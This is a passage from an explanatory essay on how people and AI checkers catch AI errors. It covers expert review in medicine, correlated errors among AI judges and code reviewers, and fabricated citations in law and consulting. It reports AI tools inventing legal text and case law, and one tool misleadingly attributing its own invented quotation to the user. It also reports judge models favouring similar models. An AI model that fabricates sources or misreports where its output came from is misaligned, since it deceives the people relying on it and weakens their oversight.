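| AI errors that the experts put right | 31 of 92 | 19 of 39 |
| Right AI answers that the experts lost | 67 of 644 | 8 of 104 |
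| Accuracy after the experts' decision | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Review helps if the AI's accuracy is below | 76% | 86% |

The dermatologists were much more accurate with CORA's help than alone, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers, 87.5% of which were correct. The PhD students working with AI were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, partly because their AI was less accurate than CORA and left them more errors to correct.

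The dermatologists' problem was only partly a lack of knowledge. In 94% of the decisions, the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right. Before seeing CORA's answers, the doctors had correctly answered 48 of the questions it got wrong, about half of its errors. So their knowledge could have been very valuable, but they often couldn't tell which of the two answers to trust. More knowledge would help with that too, since in 61 of the 67 cases where they lost a right answer, the doctor had stuck to their own mistake.

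The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. With the 99% model, the expert would do more good than harm if the model's average error were at least 5.5 times as serious as hers. That could easily be true if the model's errors are missed cancers and hers are unnecessary follow-up scans. The *EduPanel* raters caught large errors more often than small ones, which would also make a review more valuable than its effect on accuracy suggests. A reviewer who doubts an answer could also ask a colleague or order a test instead of overwriting it. A false alarm would then take time and money but need not spoil a right answer.

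### Doctors who scored lower than the model

Like the dermatologists, other doctors have done worse with a model's help than the model did alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work on difficult written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group each doctor was in marked the reasoning. Sánchez gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment, the model alone also did better than every group of radiologists.

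Nobody knows why the doctors in the GPT-4 trial gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be a failure of review, or they may have asked the model poor questions and so never seen the answers that earned it 92%. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither. The trial used only six cases, and its results are compatible with a gain of up to 8 points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance.

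These results weaken the critics' practical advice. An expert who checks everything and always trusts her own judgment over the model's can make a good model's work worse, and this becomes more likely as the model improves. A novice who can't look anything up is even more likely to make it worse. Both points support relying on AI, but the trials don't show that models have surpassed experts in general, because the written cases leave out much of the work. Someone has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and written them down. DHInsights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026) covers a newer study in *Science*, in which a model outperformed doctors on several clinical tasks. Peter Brodeur, one of the study's researchers, says they are "in no way" claiming that AI is ready to replace physicians.

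Leaving a model unchecked is also safe only if somebody knows how accurate it is at the task. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers established which patients had sepsis across 38,455 hospital stays and compared the results with the model's warnings, they found that it had missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it saw one alert at a time, so, as Sánchez notes, they could not judge its performance across all patients.

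## When the checker also relies on AI

If one check lets errors through, an obvious remedy is to add a second, and the cheapest option is another AI model. Many software teams now use AI reviewers because coding agents produce code faster than people can read it. The objection's fourth premise was that such a checker tends to miss the same errors, and researchers have measured how often that happens.

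### What correlation does to a second check

Suppose one checker has a miss rate of m1 and another a miss rate of m2. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given wrong output is m1·m2. In general it is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

where r is the correlation between their misses. The formula is the ordinary definition of correlation, rearranged. If each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0, r is the amount by which joint misses exceed m1·m2, divided by the square root, which is the product of the two checkers' standard deviations. It is 0 when the misses are independent, and 1 when the checkers miss exactly the same outputs.

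If two checkers each miss 40% of the same 100 wrong outputs, one checker alone lets 40 through. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 16 errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.16 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.28, so 28 get past both. The second checker then catches 12 of the 40 errors that the first one missed, half the 24 it would catch if the misses were independent.

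A less able checker can therefore be the better choice. In this example, an independent second checker with a miss rate of 60% would leave 24 errors, four fewer than the correlated checker with a miss rate of only 40%.

Two checkers can have correlated errors without any common training, because some errors are harder to see and both will tend to miss them. The studies of experts in the previous section give a rough estimate of how strongly a person's errors correlate with a model's. Before the PhD students in the *DeepFact* study saw the AI fact-checker's verdicts, they and the fact-checker were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden claims. Chance would give about 15, so the correlation (r) was roughly 0.02. For the dermatologists and CORA, it was about 0.15.

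### How often models share errors

Models share errors much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

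This agreement rate is not r, because it leaves out how often two models are wrong together. The rate matters when someone checks an answer by asking a second model the same question. In an invented example, one model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, and a second model also gets 12 of those 20 wrong. With an agreement rate of 60%, the second model gives the same wrong answer to about seven of the 12, which confirms those errors. If it picked its wrong answers at random, it would confirm four. Kim and Garg's team also used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model generally overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger ones, because it marked right answers wrong on every question it had got wrong.

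Accurate models agree a great deal simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

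If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, the result would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The paper's version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, too, more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The same researchers had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without giving the markers an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

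These models are old now. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones as judges that choose the better of two responses, and measured r directly. They calculate that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average r of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. The table compares other panels on the same 400 pairs of responses.

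| Panel | Average accuracy | Average r | Independent judges it is worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of these together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the small models did. With an error rate of 8% and r = 0.56, the formula predicts that any two of them will both be wrong on 4.8 pairs in 100, compared with 0.6 for independent judges. This means that when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but voting raised the accuracy of these three by only about a point.

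Accuracy can still matter more than independence. Two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16 pairs in 100, more than three times as often as two of the leading ones. The mixed panel was equivalent to more independent judges than any other panel, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate than the leading models (71.3% against 68.0%).

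Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of the correlation. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges each make independent errors on 4% of pairs. Each judge will appear to be wrong on nearly 8% of pairs, and r will be about 0.46, because when the reference is wrong, both judges are marked wrong for answering correctly. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the references hardly changed r for their ten small-model judges. But those judges made so many errors of their own that a few bad references would barely affect r. The same doubt applies to every finding that more accurate models share more errors.

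Changing the design of the checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On the wrong verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, the language models agreed with it 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that here, too, the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

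### Ninety patches that passed their tests

In a November 2026 experiment, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested AI reviewers on plausible errors that nobody had planted (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). They collected 90 patches, or proposed changes to a program, that coding agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and so counted as solutions. Under stricter tests and a recheck of the results, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

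Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They had the problem report and the code, and could run commands and write their own tests. They could not go online or see the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
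| Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

The miss rate was between 45% and 78%, while the false alarm rate never exceeded 20%. More effort helped, though raising Opus from medium to high effort caught only one more wrong patch. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark fail the stricter tests. At that rate, 83% of patches are right without any review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort. This is an improvement, but Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting reliably screens out wrong patches.

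Their counts also show how much a second AI review would have helped. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected five of them. An independent reviewer with Haiku's miss rate would have rejected about 13, so r is about 0.57. Between Opus at medium effort and Opus at high effort, r is about 0.89. When the researchers had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it never changed a verdict. All three models are from Anthropic, so a reviewer from another company might have caught more.

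These miss rates may be overestimates, because the stricter tests come from the official fix and some of them check behaviour that the problem report never asked for. A language model (Opus 5.5 again) judged that this was true of the tests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the miss rates at high effort are 35% for Opus, 39% for Sonnet and 48% for Haiku, and the remaining 23 patches are too few to establish that effort helps. The researchers also changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews, but the original labels lead to the same conclusions about effort. Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject because they work at Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI review of this kind, though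 the results do little to promote such reviews.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written feedback described the defect that made it wrong. Language models did this count, and no person checked it. The reviewer may have decided, sometimes correctly, that the defect was outside the scope of the problem report. A person who reads only the verdict won't learn about the defect, and one who reads the feedback has to know the program well enough to decide whether the defect matters.

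Opus may have missed some of the errors because it already knew the official fixes. Given only the problem report, it could reproduce 67% of the lines changed in those fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the report, which suggests it had seen many of the fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for problems whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 27% of the wrong patches for other problems. It may accept patches that resemble the fix it remembers, or the remembered problems may just be harder to review.

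### A rule that the reviewers did not know

More effort is unlikely to help when the output depends on a rule the models never learned, or learned wrongly. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one bug in each of several short programs and had Claude review each program five times. Claude always found textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, but did worse when the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade.

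One program estimated an interest rate between two known rates using linear interpolation, but the bond market's convention is log-linear. Halfway between 2 and 8, the linear method gives 5 and the log-linear method gives 4. In all five runs, Claude raised a minor point about sorting and said the code was correct. A test written from a specification that stated the convention caught the bug immediately.

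Zietsman then gave five more bugs to tools from four companies. Aviation rules require a fuel reserve of 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft, and one program had swapped the two. Claude stated the swapped figures as the actual rule in all five runs. OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, which ran on a Claude model, also missed the error every time. Gemini always caught it, but a majority vote of the four would have passed the program. Another bug broke a rule about the order of medical diagnosis codes, and all four tools missed it in every run.

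The study is tiny, and its author wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were, so the tests' perfect score means little. The study is useful because it shows how reviewers can agree for a bad reason. Gemini's success shows that a different model can sometimes supply the missing rule, but nobody could have known which model to believe without looking the rule up.

### Criticisms that human reviewers had not made

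An AI reviewer can add a good deal when people have written the work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the submitted versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could read the supplementary files and run the papers' code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews and from the journals' human reviewers.

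About 26% of the AI criticisms had not been raised by any of a paper's human reviewers. The scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct, so roughly one in five AI criticisms was a valid point that the human reviewers had missed. Just under half of that 26% were correct, significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
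| Best-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers raised more false criticisms than the best human did, but more of their points were worth acting on. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have kept trivial ones out.

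Adding more AI reviewers contributed fewer new criticisms than it would have if the reviewers were independent. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as another human would (26%). Three AI reviewers together made 46% of them. Three independent reviewers would have made about 61%, although part of that gap arises because some criticisms are easier to think of. Among pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% were essentially the same, compared with 3% for two humans. Length explains part of the difference, because human reviews averaged about nine criticisms, and longer lists produce more unrelated pairs.

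Other comparisons suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from the AAAI-26 conference, which gave its submissions an AI review. Of the human reviewers and committee members who replied, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would likely have caught. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' comments on code, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

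### People who review with AI help

These studies kept the human and AI reviews separate. In practice, a reviewer often reads the AI's review before finishing their own, so the two may no longer make errors independently. In *DeepFact*, seeing the fact-checker's verdicts made students more accurate, but the fact-checker had also made 20 of their 28 remaining mistakes. The correlation between the students' errors and the fact-checker's rose from about 0.02 to about 0.49, so a further check by a similar model would have added less than before.

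Experiments on AI-assisted review have had mixed results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews shifted the developers' attention, and the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They did much better than unaided people on the 46 questions the model had got right, but no better on the 76 it had got wrong. This result counts against plans to send people only the cases in which the model is unsure.

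*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Participants checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which courts issue when a defendant fails to respond. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

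How the AI's help is presented also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human raters relied too much on an assistant when they saw its full output. Showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this problem, but they then no longer did significantly better than unaided raters when the model was right. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) treats it as an open question whether scientific peer reviewers catch errors in AI suggestions or pass them on.

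### When an AI check adds information

A check is informative only if it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 90.5% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 10.5 points. If the checker shares more of the model's errors and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 2.6 points.

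Across 37 openly available models, the gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. It was also larger for maths and logic than for factual questions. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but somewhat less likely to accept them from other families. A second check may also add little because some models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs. However, the models tested were mid-sized, and the high correlation between GPT, Claude and Grok suggests that using a checker from a different company may help less among the strongest models.

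The reviewer's ability also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and submitted a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

| Written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
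|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13, so review by another company's model made Claude's work worse overall. Even with Claude's repairs, GPT-5.5's programs did slightly worse than Claude's own unreviewed programs, at about twice the cost. Since the reviewer could rewrite the whole program, some of the improvement may come from Claude solving the problem from scratch.

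An AI check therefore helps most when the reviewer is at least as able as the author and tends to make different mistakes, as with the scientists' papers. It helps least when a model checks its own work, or when both models lack the same rule. A person can't tell which case applies just from seeing two models approve an output. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring how much the models' mistakes overlap on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which requires someone who knows enough to supply those answers.

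## Law, consulting and accounting: errors that reached courts and clients

A defence lawyer in a New York trademark case found the cases for his brief through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never looked up the cases himself, and 14 of the 60 he cited did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that the judge ordered him to explain. His response contained another false citation, and so did the reply brief he tried to file next. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

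Lawyers, consultants and accountants put their names on their work and can lose money, clients or a licence if it is wrong, so they have stronger reasons to catch errors than the volunteers in most experiments.

### Invented citations

An invented court case is among the easiest plausible errors to check, because anyone can look it up. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free lookup tool, and its service for software developers compares citations with more than 18 million real ones, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Lawyers have also had plenty of warning. In *Mata v. Avianca*, in 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

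Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of what has happened since. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on AI-hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone isn't enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation. (He also offers a tool of his own for checking references.)

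The database had 2,334 cases in November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by that date. Not every entry records a punishment. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and where a court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000.

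The total may now be growing more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But some decisions reach the database late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise somewhat. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and 2,334 on 23 November. Only 117 of those were from the fourth quarter, so Charlotin had added at least 33 decisions from before October.

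Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports about one documented American hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the true rate is almost certainly higher because courts only record what somebody catches. Its total of 40 million cases also includes any in which nobody used AI or cited a precedent. Nobody knows the rate among filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

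Some people may not realize that they are relying on a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior British prosecutor had cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

### Cork v Smith

In the English case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), an insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court to transfer his cases to someone else. The draft order also released him from liability for his past work. Such applications are routine, and judges usually grant them without a hearing. But Judge Mullen asked what power he had to grant the release where a company was in liquidation. He pieces together the law firm's reply from emails, witness statements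 and 59 pages of AI chat.

A junior solicitor, called "Lawyer A" in the judgment, put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool first suggested rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which covers inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, and the tool produced a paragraph (5) that expressly allowed the court to release the outgoing practitioner. The real paragraph (5) covers who may apply when one of the practitioners is an administrator. Lawyer A had the tool draft a letter to the court that quoted the invented text.

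Two people were supposed to check the letter, but neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI, and neither looked up the rule. The senior associate had once searched the legislation for this power without finding it, so she thought Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The supervising partner, a solicitor for more than 25 years, assumed the quotation was accurate and replied that the documents looked "good to go". The associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

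The judge found the error because the rule surprised him. He consulted that chapter from time to time and had never noticed such a power, so he looked up the paragraph on the government's legislation website and in a textbook, then searched the rules for the quoted phrases. Almost anyone who read the paragraph would have seen the error. The judge's expertise gave him a reason to read it, and the senior associate had much the same reason but explained it away.

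The firm's second letter made things worse. When the court asked where the wording came from, Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the tool. It replied that the wording appeared nowhere in the rule and that the firm should say so frankly. Lawyer A asked it to explain in the letter why the first letter had cited paragraph (5). The senior associate, who still assumed someone had done some research, wanted the letter to say that the text was a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the chat, and the tool filled in the sources.

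Judge Mullen could not accept this explanation. He was satisfied that the associate and the partner had not meant to mislead him, and he made no final findings about Lawyer A, who had given no statement. Pinsent Masons reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The judge wrote that if the firm had admitted the real reason at once and apologized, he might have done no more than make sure it paid those costs.

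### The Sullivan & Cromwell apology

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, made similar errors in an emergency motion it filed in New York's bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The firm represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands who are pursuing the Prince Group and its owner, Chen Zhi. The motion contained invented or incorrect citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*.

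Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologized to the judge in a letter on 18 April. He wrote that the firm had not followed its own protocols or properly reviewed the citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's separate standard review also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Press coverage of the apology did not identify who drafted the motion. The firm listed the errors in a schedule, reread its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI (Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* covers the letter).

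An opponent is good at catching errors because it has a paid team and a motive to embarrass the other side. Pinsent Masons had no opponent, and Judge Mullen noted that this leaves a court particularly exposed.

Judges can also introduce these errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision, misidentified parties and invented passages of legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool in drafting it. In October 2026 the appeal court cancelled the judge's injunction and moved the case to another judge.

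### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

A client who buys expert advice is often poorly placed to check it. Australia's employment department agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department published the report in 2025, and Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

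The department published a corrected version that October. It disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if its footnote is false, but readers can no longer use the footnotes to judge. Deloitte's own reviewers and the department had both missed the error. As in *Cork v Smith*, the person who noticed it knew the field well enough to find a source odd, and a simple search could then confirm the suspicion.

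### Real sources, wrong statements

Looking up a citation shows only that the source exists. The source may not support the point, a later court may have overturned it, or a legislature may have amended it. Hicks sorts such errors by what catches them. Finding out that a case doesn't support the point requires reading it carefully. Lawyers can find overturned cases with a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision. If a brief concedes a point unnecessarily, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice.

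Charlotin's database includes some of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, which sells legal documents, analyzed 3,609 errors and classified 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations.

The share of misdescriptions is probably too low. An invented case is strong evidence of AI use, and a court can establish in a minute that it doesn't exist. A misdescribed case looks like an ordinary mistake or aggressive advocacy. The opponent has to read it and object, the judge has to agree, and the judge then has to attribute the error to AI before it fits Charlotin's rule. Many disputes settle before that. Contracts, tax advice and consultants' reports rarely come before a judge at all. If a misdescribed case were a quarter as likely as an invented one to end up in a ruling, LawDistrict's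 53 to 26 would correspond to 53 to 104 in the filings themselves. (The factor of a quarter is invented, since nobody has measured it.)

Entries from early 2026 fit this explanation. The first 50 decisions in an older copy of Charlotin's database are dated 13 to 26 January. In 47 of them, the filing cited at least one invented case. Sixteen involved misdescribed material, and 15 of those also involved an invented case. Careless filings may tend to contain both, but it also looks as though courts mostly discover misdescriptions after an invented case has made them suspicious. If so, courts would lose the clue that leads them to misdescriptions as models invent fewer cases.

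*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that specialist legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their tests, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those tools searched real legal databases, and the researchers also counted answers whose cited source did not support them, so the results include errors that are harder to spot. The tools they tested are now old, but Hicks cites a newer test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. It found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or left out strong arguments from earlier filings.

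Surveys of the legal profession provide little evidence about errors. Hicks cites one by 8am, which sells software to law firms, in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI at work. In another, by Law360 Pulse, 96% of summer associates reported using AI, up from 80% a year earlier. Law360 belongs to LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools with AI. Both companies benefit if AI use looks normal. Even if the figures are right, they only show how many people use the tools, and nobody checked the respondents' work.

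### How a warning disappeared between drafts

Errors also become harder to catch when a document loses its caveats before reaching the reader. DELEGATE-52 showed that models can corrupt a document over repeated edits, but in *Cork v Smith* a person removed the caveat. The AI chat and the emails record what happened.

| Step | How the text of the rule appeared | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's answer to Lawyer A, 20 March | As a quotation, from "general legal knowledge" | Not fully confident of the wording; check the official version |
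| Lawyer A's email to the senior associate, 20 March | As a quotation, in bold | None |
| Tool's further answers, 30 March, from 2.27pm | As a quotation | Could not find the official text; check it or present it as a paraphrase |
| Letter to the court, 30 March, 2.51pm | In italics, after the words "which provides as follows" | None |

The tool did warn of the error, but only the most junior person saw the warning. The supervisors and the judge received the text without it, and the error looked correct. The warning also focused on the wrong problem. It cast doubt on the exact wording but presented the substance as correct, which could lead a busy reader to think that only a comma or two was at stake.

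Shortly before filing, Lawyer A asked the tool where the quotation had come from. It answered that Lawyer A had supplied it in an earlier message. This was true, but the tool had invented the quotation, Lawyer A had repeated it when asking for the draft, and nobody had looked at the rule.

Lawyer A responded to the last warning by removing the quotation marks. In the American case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a lawyer similarly deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law they had supported. The judge called it a cover-up, according to Vaquill, and the lawyer-related payments reached $110,204.38. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed false quotation marks but left the false law. Such changes make a filing more dangerous to rely on because they remove what a reader could most easily have checked.

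### What courts and professional bodies require

Lawyers' duty to check their research is older than AI, and courts have mostly applied it without new rules. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. Judge Mullen added that supervisors should make juniors check every reference and be open about whether they used AI. Under the solicitors' code, supervisors remain accountable for work others do on their behalf.

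In the United States, Rule 11 makes a lawyer who signs a federal court filing responsible for its contents. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI. As Vaquill notes, the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, but a firm then needs to know how often its tools are wrong.

Courts disagree about whether to require a special certificate. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate for AI use but decided against it. Other courts impose one as a penalty. A judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to swear, with every filing, to having personally checked all citations and quotations.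 A Montana court instead ordered a man representing himself to file paper copies of every authority he cited. Copies have an advantage over a signature because a filer can't obtain a real copy of a case that doesn't exist, although the lawyers in *Mata* filed copies of fabricated opinions.

Courts want lawyers to disclose errors quickly. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected their filing. The court said that lawyers who discover such an error must immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose its source.

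Accounting bodies state the duty more generally. Since December 2024 the international ethics code has required accountants to decide whether a technology's output is suitable for their purpose before they use it. Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. It also reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Audit files are confidential, so nobody can use them to compile an equivalent of Charlotin's database. As a result, the lack of public scandals is weak evidence that accountants make fewer of these errors.

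### Ordinary carelessness, or something new

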